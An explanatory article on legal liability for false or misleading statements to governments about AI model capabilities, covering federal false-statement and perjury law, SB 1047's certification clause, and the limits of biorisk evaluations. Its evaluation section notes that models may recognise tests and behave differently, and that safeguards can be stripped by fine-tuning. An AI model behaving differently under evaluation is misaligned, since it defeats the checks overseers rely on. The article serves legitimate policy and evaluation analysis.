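# Legal liability for misstatements to government about AI model capabilities

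## Misstatements, capabilities and downstream users: the basic ideas

Companies that build advanced AI models increasingly have to tell governments what those models can do and how dangerous they are. A misstatement is a statement that is false or that misleads by omission. Legal liability for misstatements concerns whether the company, or the person who signed, should be fined or prosecuted, and how much they must have known. Most of the American law on the subject is older than AI, and Congress wrote it with loan applications, mine-safety records and share offerings in mind. California, New York and the European Union have since added rules for AI developers. AI is a difficult case because a developer may not know everything its own model can do, and cannot know what later users will do with it.

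Suppose a developer tells a regulator in writing that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. To punish the company or one of its officers for that statement, an agency or prosecutor generally has to show that the statement is false or misleading, that it is material (capable of influencing the official who receives it), that the speaker had whatever mental state the statute requires, and that the statute covers that defendant.

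### What would make the sentence false

"Cannot" is a claim about capability. For a regulator's purposes a capability is what someone can get a model to do with some realistic set of instructions, tools, further training and effort. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a machine-learning paper on transferring abilities between models, offers a more formal version. Take a range of questions *Q* and a range of prompts *P*, score the model *M* on each pairing with a metric *m*, and average the scores. The capability is present if

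$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\left[\,m(M; q, p)\,\right] \geq \tau$$

where the average must stay significantly above the baseline τ and must survive small rewordings. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes the matching point about failure: a single failed item is an observation and no diagnosis, since the model may have stumbled over ambiguous wording or the grading software may have misread its answer. A developer who has watched a model fail one question about growing a pathogen has learned very little.

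An average score is a poor guide to danger, though. A model that refuses ninety-nine phrasings of a request and answers the hundredth scores close to zero, but anyone who finds that phrasing gets the answer. For a safety claim, the best result from a realistic attempt matters more than the average, and testers call the work of obtaining it elicitation. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which the model acquires only through training. If a developer writes that a model "cannot" do something, the statement is already false if the capability is latent, even if no test has revealed it, but if the capability is absent, the statement is true until someone trains the model to do it.

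A downstream user is anyone who uses, adapts or builds on a model after its developer has made it available. Examples include a hospital that connects the model to a search tool and a hobbyist who removes its safeguards. Such post-training modifications change what the model can do. In a statement about capabilities, "this model" might therefore mean only the version the developer tested, or it might also include every version that downstream users will make from it.

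According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), a survey of federal criminal law, an answer to a fundamentally ambiguous question cannot support a conviction under the main false-statement statute. Courts interpret the similar rule in perjury cases narrowly, and loose wording does not protect a speaker who understood the question and answered falsely. A regulator who wants an enforceable answer still has good reason to define "help", "novice" and "this model" before asking.

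### The federal offense, and how perjury differs

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code is the general American law against lying to federal officials. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement, uses a document containing one, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme, in any matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. The statement need not be made under oath. The maximum prison term is five years, or eight in cases involving terrorism or certain sex crimes. The maximum fine is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. Only a fine based on gain or loss is likely to be significant for a large AI company.

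Materiality is easy to prove. A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision, or is capable of influencing it, even if the official saw through it. The biological-weapon sentence would plainly be material to an agency deciding whether to restrict a model. As the Congressional Research Service notes, a later correction does not undo the offense, although a very quick one may suggest that the falsehood never had a chance to influence anybody.

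Concealment is harder to prosecute than a false statement because the prosecutor must show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. A developer that volunteers a reassuring test result and withholds an alarming one may not be liable under section 1001's concealment provision if no law required it to report either. Section 1001 also generally doesn't cover a letter to a state agency, though several courts have applied it where federal money or federal rules were involved.

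Perjury under federal law further requires that the speaker took an oath or, since 1976, signed a declaration "under penalty of perjury", and did not believe what he declared. Literal truth is a complete defense. In the leading case, *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a man was asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had once had one himself. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction, holding that the questioner was responsible for pressing for a direct answer. The general perjury statute also requires a second witness, or other corroboration, to prove that the statement was false.

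The maximum prison term for perjury is also five years, so the oath does little to raise the penalty, but it does change who bears it. A company is liable for crimes that its employees commit within their authority and at least partly for its benefit, and courts have convicted companies under section 1001. Courts have rarely if ever convicted a company of perjury, and in practice prosecutors charge individuals. This difference is relevant to the dispute over SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that at one stage would have required developers to certify safety under penalty of perjury. The officer who signs such a certification may also know less than the staff who ran the tests. An officer who believed the statement because an alarming result never reached them has not committed perjury.

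### What the speaker knew

Lawyers grade the mental states between a blameless mistake and a lie. The table applies the usual grades to the biological-weapon sentence, assuming it turns out to be false.

| Mental state | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The speaker took reasonable care and was wrong | Skilled testers tried hard and found nothing; a technique invented a year later draws the ability out |
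| Negligence | The speaker should have known of a substantial risk of falsity, but did not | The developer sells the model with web search and never thought to test it that way |
| Recklessness | The speaker knew of a substantial and unjustified risk of falsity | Testers warned that a two-day trial could not support the sentence, and the officer sent it anyway |
| Deliberate ignorance | The speaker thought the statement was probably false and acted to avoid finding out | The officer expects a trial with novices to go badly and cancels it before the results arrive |
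| Knowing falsehood | The speaker knew the statement was false | The officer has read results showing that novices succeeded with the model's help |

Section 1001 is at the demanding end of the range of mental-state requirements. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant knew both that the statement was untrue and that making it was unlawful, according to the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Willfully*, guidance on jury instructions from the federal appeals court for the western states. At the other end, the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* (Latin for "guilty mind") describes a class of regulatory offenses that may require no guilty mental state at all. Under such a rule, even the developer in the table's top row could be liable.

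Deliberate ignorance, which American courts also call willful blindness, matters here because a company that controls its own testing can choose what it finds out. The standard account comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any American patent. It did not tell the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter. The Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known of the patent, and gave particular weight to its failure to inform its own lawyer.

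Under the test, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, which the Supreme Court rejected as too weak. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but in *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the Congressional Research Service expected the test to set the standard for federal crimes that require knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and should not count as such. Prosecutors had already been using the idea of willful blindness for decades. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 910 Knowingly and Willfully* cites older appeals-court decisions for the view that "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth" can prove knowledge under section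 1001.

An AI developer could closely repeat Pentalpha's conduct by hiring an outside laboratory to test a model for biological risk and not mentioning that an internal trial had already gone badly. A developer that never got round to testing would be negligent or reckless, and section 1001 probably would not apply. The willful blindness test also leaves a gap, because its first part depends on how likely the speaker thinks the fact is, regardless of how bad it would be. An executive who sees a one-in-ten chance that a model could help build a weapon does not believe in a "high probability", and so can decline to investigate without being willfully blind, even though most people would consider that chance an excellent reason to investigate. A statute that punishes recklessness could cover this case.

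### When a sincere opinion misleads

Developers can also soften a statement by putting "we believe" in front of it. The leading authority on that phrase is another corporate dispute, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug makers. Pension funds that had bought the shares also sued, under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which does not require a buyer to prove intent to deceive.

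The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Its example was a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor has just overtaken them. Her claim is false even though her mistake is innocent, but it would have been true if she had begun with "I believe", because she does believe it. An opinion can still be false if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false statement of fact, such as a claim that the televisions use a patented technology when they do not.

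Section 11 also covers omissions that make a statement misleading, so even a sincere opinion can create liability. A reader may reasonably assume that an opinion rests on suitable inquiry and fits what the speaker knows. "We believe our conduct is lawful" can mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. It does not mislead merely because one junior attorney had doubts and six senior colleagues did not. A claim to have 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse suggests more checking than a claim to have enough. Hedges and disclaimers in the surrounding text also affect whether an opinion misleads. Omnicare argued that such liability would deter companies from offering opinions at all, but the Court found nothing to suggest this.

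Applied to AI, this reasoning would make the statement "we believe this model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" misleading if the developer had asked only a dozen questions, even if everyone at the company was sincere. It is less clear whether the developer could omit that one of seven evaluators disagreed. That depends on what the reader reasonably expects, and a safety official may expect to hear about dissent that an investor would not. *Omnicare* does not govern such letters because it interprets a civil securities statute. But the U.S. Supreme Court found the same principles in the general law of misrepresentation, especially where the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks, as an AI developer does.

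Criminal statutes can give listeners less protection against half-truths. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had borrowed $219,000 from a bank that failed. He told federal officials that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of one of his three loans, and did not mention the rest, according to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025). A jury convicted him under a statute against false statements to bank regulators. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this statute does not cover statements that are misleading but true, though it left open whether Thompson's statement was false, according to the ABA Journal's *Merely misleading statements aren't illegal under false statements law, Supreme Court says*. Section 1001 is worded differently and includes "fraudulent" statements and concealment, so *Thompson* does not settle whether it covers half-truths. Legislators who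 want to penalize half-truths about AI models would do well to say so in the statute.

### Test reports, capability conclusions and forecasts

How well a developer can know whether its statement is true depends on what the statement describes. A test report describes a past event, such as a trial in which novices with the model completed no more steps than novices without it. The developer ran the trial and holds the logs. If the figures are wrong or unfavorable runs are missing, somebody at the company was in a position to know, and an investigator who obtains the logs has a fair chance of proving it.

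"This model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" is a capability conclusion. It extends the trial's result to every realistic prompt, tool and training method that nobody tried, and no finite set of tests can rule out a latent capability. The developer knows what it tested, how confident its staff are and which results point the other way, but not whether the conclusion is true. If it leaves out "we believe", it states the conclusion as fact, as the executive did about her televisions, and only the mental-state requirement protects it from punishment for an honest error.

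The developer knows even less when it makes a forecast, such as "nobody will use this model to build a weapon". The outcome depends on the skill and motives of strangers, and on modifications they have not yet made. When it signs the forecast, the only facts the developer can misstate are its own belief and the grounds for it. It could do so, for example, by predicting that the safeguards will hold when its own engineers had removed them in an afternoon. Punishing the developer because a sincere and well-grounded forecast failed would mean punishing it for what somebody else did.

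One sentence may combine a test result, an opinion about what the model can do, and a prediction about its users: "Because novices failed in our trial, we believe the model cannot help them, and we expect no misuse." A prosecutor who doubted this statement would do best to start with the claim that novices failed.

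## California's SB 1047: certifying safety under penalty of perjury

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse and to report to the state on how they did so. Until August, the bill would also have exposed anyone who lied in some of those reports to prosecution for perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, so no officer signed a certificate under it and no court interpreted one.

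### What developers had to certify, and when

The bill applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and others of similar ability. The version introduced on February 7, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to decide before training such a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, they had to "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included enabling a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. Developers had to leave a margin for safety and allow for post-training modifications.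 A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts trained the model further to demonstrate it.

A developer that made the determination had to send its reasons to a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, in a certification under penalty of perjury. The bill then exempted the developer from nearly all other duties. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to secure the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, write a safety and security protocol, and test the model when training ended. If the test results were reassuring, the developer could make the determination then. If not, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a certification of compliance every year. The February text applied the penalty of perjury only to the certification made before training.

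The only sworn statement therefore concerned a model that did not yet exist. The bill offered one fairly safe basis for it: a developer could make the determination if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or than another model that already had a determination. But the bill's threshold was about ten times the computing power used for any model of the day, and few companies would pay for that much computing to get a model weaker than existing ones.

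By March 20 the bill also had a correction rule. A developer that made a good-faith error about the determination would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of completing the training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties it had skipped (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so developers did not have to consider one. It also added the words "under penalty of perjury" to the certificate that followed training and to the officer's annual certificate. The Legislature's April 8 text did not have those words in the annual certificate. Critics paid most attention to the oath before training, but the April 16 changes, which made that oath optional,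 were the first to leave developers of covered models no way to comply without a sworn statement.

On June 5 the California Legislature softened the standard. Instead of having to "reasonably exclude" a hazard, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have one. The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

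The exemption disappeared two weeks later. In its analysis for a hearing on June 18, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said that asking developers to assess a model before it exists was confusing. It also saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill based on the assumption that all models of that size were risky. Under the committee's amendments, every developer of a covered model would write a protocol before training and assess the model before release. Developers would still have to submit two sworn certificates of compliance, one within 30 days of first release and another every year, signed by a senior officer. The annual certificate had to describe the critical harms that the model or its derivatives "may reasonably cause or enable", the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and what the officer had read and relied on before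 signing.

In mid-August legislators removed perjury from the bill. According to Tech Policy Press, they replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones, abolished the Frontier Model Division, and changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". They also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred, as the AI developer Anthropic had requested. The final text still required the same senior officer to sign a "statement of compliance", with much the same contents, and send it to the attorney general. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed 30 to 9, according to Plural Policy, a legislative tracker, but the governor vetoed it a month later.

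### The case against the clause

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, told the Assembly committee that the exemption put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" because they had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but had to know that before they trained it.

The strongest version of the argument went beyond timing, because the developer also had to rule out abilities that strangers might later add to the model with money, data and tools it would never see. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, supplied some of the best evidence for this objection. Under the June 5 text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified copy until someone fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data) using more than a quarter of the computing power used to train the original. The committee's amendments set the limit at 3 × 10^25 operations,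 nearly a third of the 10^26 threshold. Yet according to leaked and perhaps unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million, could begin to change a model's behavior. The committee admitted that it was "not clear" whether a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range.

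Under the bill, an exemption was unreasonable if the developer ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, and a risk was foreseeable if any developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. The text did not require that other developer to have published its finding, so a company could apparently lose its exemption because of a risk a competitor had discovered and kept to itself.

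The prospect of prison increased alarm about the bill. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned of severe penalties for new developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill covered people who fine-tuned models, regardless of how much they spent on training. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, collected these statements and treated them as misreadings of the bill.

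No version of the bill required a developer to swear that a model was safe before training it, so critics overstated the catch-22. Even under the February version, a developer could conclude that it was unable to make the determination, accept the bill's other duties and train the model anyway. From April it could skip the determination altogether. Developers had to swear only if they wanted an exemption from those duties. The committee was still right to withdraw that offer, because it rewarded confidence about a model that nobody had tested.

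Andreessen Horowitz's objection was slightly stronger than Brookings acknowledged. The June amendments treated a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model, regardless of cost, and legislators only later added a $10 million minimum. But supporters estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $100 million or more, so the fine-tuning would have cost about $30 million, far more than a small startup could afford.

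The objection about strangers is harder to dismiss, and removing the exemption did not answer it. Until August, an officer still had to certify under oath a protocol that gave reasonable assurance about "covered model derivatives", including copies other people had modified.

### What perjury means in California

Wiener replied that neither honest mistakes nor harms that a model causes are perjury. He added, in a letter that Brookings quotes, "Incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury." Section 118 of the Penal Code, as quoted by the defense firm Shouse Law, supports him because it applies to a person who willfully states as true a material matter "which he or she knows to be false". It covers written certificates made under penalty of perjury as well as testimony, and the maximum sentence is four years.

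Materiality is slightly harder to prove in California than under federal law, where a statement need only be capable of influencing a decision. In *People v. Rubio* (2004), a California appeals court held that the statement must be one that "could probably have influenced the outcome". A certificate about catastrophic risk would probably pass that test if the office that received it was responsible for advising the attorney general on violations.

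However, Wiener's reply leaves out section 125 of California's Penal Code. Under that section, a person who states without qualification that something is true, when they do not know whether it is, is treated as though they knew it was false. CALCRIM (2006), the state's standard criminal jury instructions, includes this rule as an optional passage in the same perjury instruction that Brookings cites for the need to prove knowledge. According to CALCRIM's notes for judges, the court should read the passage to the jury on request if the evidence supports it.

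Section 125 makes perjury in California cover something close to recklessness. If an officer swears that "this model cannot attack a power grid" after two days of tests and has no idea whether that is true, a prosecutor could argue that the officer's ignorance is enough for perjury. Wiener was right about predictions that developers present as predictions, but his argument was weaker for predictions they present as facts. No court has applied section 125 to a claim about an AI model, and a judge might well decide that an officer who relied on months of careful testing did know the claim was true, in the ordinary sense of "know".

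An officer could mostly avoid swearing to more than anyone could know by limiting the statement to test results, such as "In the tests described below, our staff could not get the model to attack a simulated power grid." The bill might not have allowed such wording, because it let the Frontier Model Division prescribe the format of the annual certificate. If the form had contained a flat declaration of safety, an officer would have had to either swear to it without knowing it was true or fail to file.

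### The 30-day correction rule

The correction rule protected honest developers less than it seemed to, though supporters could also cite it as proof that the bill spared them. The 30 days ran from the end of training, no matter when the developer discovered the error, so a developer that learned of a dangerous ability from a customer six months after release was already too late. The bill also required testing at the end of training only from developers without an exemption. An exempt developer therefore had no specific duty to look for an error during the one month in which it could report it.

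The rule's legal effect was also narrow. A developer that reported in time counted as complying "with this subdivision", meaning the part of the bill about exemptions before training. The rule did not change the Penal Code, so it gave no immunity from a perjury charge, though an officer who made a sincere mistake would usually not have needed immunity. In a perjury trial, an ordinary principle in CALCRIM would have helped the officer more. Under that principle, jurors may treat an attempt to correct a statement as evidence that the speaker never meant to deceive. It has no 30-day limit, but the jury decides how much weight to give the correction.

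The correction rule never covered the officer's annual certificate, and the June amendments deleted the rule along with the exemption. For the next two months, the bill included the penalty of perjury but no correction rule. A better rule would have applied to every certificate and started the correction period when the developer discovered the error.

### Is "reasonable assurance" a fact or an opinion?

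Under the versions of the bill from June onward, an officer would in effect have sworn that the company's protocol gave reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk. Both "reasonable" and "unreasonable" require judgment, and the bill set no probability for either. Two competent officers could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether to sign, without either being wrong about the facts.

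This suggests that the central claim is an opinion. A witness can still commit perjury in California by testifying to an opinion they do not honestly hold, according to *Perjury*, a guide by the defense firm WK Law. The classification matters because, under section 125, an officer who signs "our protocol provides reasonable assurance" without knowing whether it is true may be guilty if it is a statement of fact. If it is an opinion, an officer who sincerely believes it is probably safe, even with weak grounds for the belief. *Omnicare*'s rule on poorly grounded opinions is civil, and nothing in SB 1047 extended it to perjury.

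The certificate is best read as a mix of opinion and fact. Its main conclusion was an opinion, but it rested on facts the developer could check, such as whether a protocol existed, whether staff followed it, what the tests had found, and which documents the officer had reviewed. Perjury is well suited to false statements about such facts, as when an officer falsely claimed to have read the cyberattack results.

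"Compliance with the requirements of this section" is the most awkward phrase, because it treats a legal conclusion as a fact. Those requirements included implementing "reasonable safeguards". If a jury later found the safeguards unreasonable, the certificate would have been false, but the officer would have committed perjury only if they knew it was false when they signed or, arguably, if they had no idea whether it was true. The final bill partly addressed this problem by requiring "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's own conduct. Brookings expected the change to make the bill less rigorous on safety but more legally certain, because courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years.

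### The ambitious prosecutor

Some critics had a more modest fear than jail for other people's misuse. According to Brookings, they warned that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against developers. Brookings responds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even less often, because intent is so hard to prove, but it treats whether criminal liability was appropriate as a separate question.

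Perjury convictions are rare, but an officer could still spend two years under investigation. SB 1047 gave civil enforcement to the attorney general, but perjury is an ordinary crime that California's elected county district attorneys can prosecute. After a catastrophe, one of them would have good reason to look at who had signed the certificate. The developer's files would probably contain messages from employees who had worried about the model, as any serious safety team's files should, and in hindsight those messages would look like warnings.

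Still, a sincere officer would have had a good defense. The prosecutor would have had to persuade every juror that the officer knew the statement was false, or had made it without qualification while not knowing whether it was true. The clause would therefore have been most dangerous to officers who signed without checking. The certificate had to assess the risk that the protocol would fail, and an officer who had described that risk would have been hard to accuse of hiding it. Officers also had to list what they had reviewed, which would have protected those who had done the reading.

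Brookings argues that perjury is so seldom enforced that replacing the clause might not have made much difference, but also that a deliberate lie about risks of this size might deserve criminal punishment. These arguments are in some tension. If prosecutors would almost never have used the clause, critics had little reason to fear it, but it would also have done little to deter a developer tempted to lie. Its main practical effect might have been on honest executives, who tend to read a document more carefully when they sign it under penalty of perjury. Some would no doubt also have had their lawyers hedge the document so heavily that the regulator learned nothing from it.

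### One cyberattack under three sets of rules

Suppose a company spends $100 million on the computing power to train a model. Its chief technology officer signs the required document, stating that the company has complied with the law and that its testers could not get the model to attack the control systems of a power grid. Eight months later, a customer cheaply fine-tunes the model, connects it to hacking tools and blacks out a region, causing $600 million of damage. The fine-tuning is far too small to make the customer the responsible developer under the bill. The customer has committed serious crimes under any of the three sets of rules. The consequences for the company and its officer depend on which rules apply and on what the officer knew.

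| What the officer knew | June 2024 text, with perjury | Final text, August 2024 | No statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests found nothing, and the officer believed the document | No perjury | No penalty if the company took reasonable care | Victims can sue for negligence, with poor prospects |
| The officer had not read the test reports, one of which contained a warning | Possible perjury, because the officer made a flat statement in ignorance | The company may owe a penalty and damages; the bill sets no penalty for the officer | Victims can sue, and can use the report as evidence |
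| The officer had read that testers took control of a simulated grid | Perjury, with up to four years in prison | The company probably owes a penalty and damages; the bill sets no penalty for the officer | Victims have a stronger case, but there is no certificate to prosecute |

In the top row, the attack does not make the officer's statement a crime, contrary to Y Combinator's claim. Under the June text, the attorney general could also have sued the company, so perjury would have been in addition to civil liability.

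The final text capped the main penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million in this example, and at 30 percent for later violations. The penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general would therefore have to show that the company's carelessness contributed to the blackout. The false statement to the attorney general would be useful evidence, but it would be hard to argue that the statement itself caused the blackout.

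Suppose the blackout never happens, and an employee reveals that the officer in the bottom row lied. Under the June text this is still perjury, since the crime was complete when the officer submitted the certificate. Under the final text, the main penalty is probably unavailable unless the attorney general can show an imminent threat, though the attorney general could still ask for a court order. The bill forbade developers to make false or materially misleading statements about their safety protocols, but only "in a manner that violates" another state law, and its list of penalties had no fine for a false statement of compliance. Brookings described the replacement for perjury as California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government, which, if correct, means the liability had to come from outside the bill.

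The final text was stricter with outside auditors than with the company's own officer, who was likely to know far more about the model. It expressly prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports, and it provided civil penalties for auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. It had no equivalent penalty for the officer. Besides replacing prison with a fine, the August amendments therefore removed most of the bill's own punishment for a lie that had not yet led to harm.

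After the veto, the developer in this example had no duty under SB 1047 to tell California anything. An unsworn letter to a state official would not be perjury even if every line were false. The victims of the blackout could rely on the general duty of ordinary care in the state's Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee listed as existing law. But the company would blame the customer who committed the crime. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, imposes a civil fine for the false statement itself.

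## What a developer's tests show about a model, and what they miss

An officer who certifies only test results can check them against the logs. But regulators mostly want to know what the model could help a malicious person do, and a developer can't test that directly. It can't give novices a model and a laboratory and wait to see whether they produce a weapon. Instead, it gives the model a safer task that requires similar skills (a proxy task), tries to get the model's best performance, compares the score with a threshold, and then judges how dangerous the model is.

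Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, covers all of these steps for biology. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the handful of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of such weapon.

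### From a proxy task to a judgment

One of Anthropic's proxy tests for CB-2, run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, uses RNA sequences. The model receives sequences with scores from an unexplained laboratory measurement, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model cannot have memorized the answers. The skill is useful at an early stage of several routes to a weapon, but Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient", since a model could excel at it and still be no help with growing or spreading anything. A low score is reassuring only about the routes that need this skill.

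Other proxies are weaker. One test asks a model to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

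Safeguards make a model's capabilities harder to elicit, because a model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Anthropic therefore ran several tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, and Anthropic suspects its scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the released model.

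Results also depend on who is using the model. Anthropic had some of its science fellows try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and they found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that got useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers. If so, a poor trial result may be due to the testers as much as to the model.

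Anthropic chose 0.80 as the threshold for two long virology tasks, but nothing in virology changes at that score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. For the RNA puzzle, Anthropic compared the model's average over eight attempts with the results of 57 people from the American job market for machine learning in biology. The lower benchmark is an average above the 75th percentile of those people, and the higher one is an average above the best of them. Mythos 5.1 met only the lower benchmark, although one of its eight attempts at prediction beat every human participant. An attacker who could tell which attempt was best would use that one.

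None of these scores settles whether a model has reached CB-2, and Anthropic relied heavily on people to decide. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

In another exercise, teams of biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the strongest generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure.

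Anthropic acknowledged that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this exercise, but concluded that the model was still below CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, its plans were overoptimistic, and it made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Competent people could disagree and take the result as a sign that the model had begun to replace specialists. "The model does not cross CB-2" is therefore an opinion in *Omnicare*'s sense, and could mislead if the company had withheld results that undercut it. Anthropic published the unfavorable results next to its conclusion, so the conclusion is hard to attack as misleading even if it turns out to be wrong.

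### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a model to complete a dangerous task and every attempt fails. If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

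The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95 percent of the time. The failures do not rule out a rate of 1 percent, and at that rate a million similar attempts would yield about 10,000 successes. One person would need 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

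| Attempts, all of them failures | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes in a million similar attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 312,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at the RNA puzzle. The bound does not apply to that puzzle because its scores are graded, but eight straight failures on a pass-or-fail test would leave open a success rate of almost one in three. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need three million straight failures, which is feasible for a short question that software can grade but not for a 16-hour exercise with biologists.

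The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 1 percent, because that probability also depends on how likely the ability seemed before anyone ran the test.

The calculation assumes that the grader recognizes every success. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 2 percent. The calculation also assumes that attempts outside the test involve the same version of the model, similar instructions and tools, and about as much time. It therefore doesn't cover a patient attacker with better software, or changes that others make to the model after release. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

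Independence is the assumption that testers can most easily break without noticing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models six attempts at each of 544 questions chosen to be easy for people. A typical question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered a question correctly four times out of four in about 91.5 percent of cases. It did so in 97.5 percent. It mostly solved a question every time or failed it every time, so repeating a question revealed little. Testers who reach 300 attempts by trying 30 prompts ten times each may have closer to 30 independent attempts, and a bound near 10 percent.

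Trying only one wording is riskier still. The researchers wrote their questions in groups of four, changing names, order or layout but keeping the same logic. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced 11 failures in 324. A tester who used only the difficult version would have concluded that most of these models could not do the reasoning, though they almost always got it right in the other versions.

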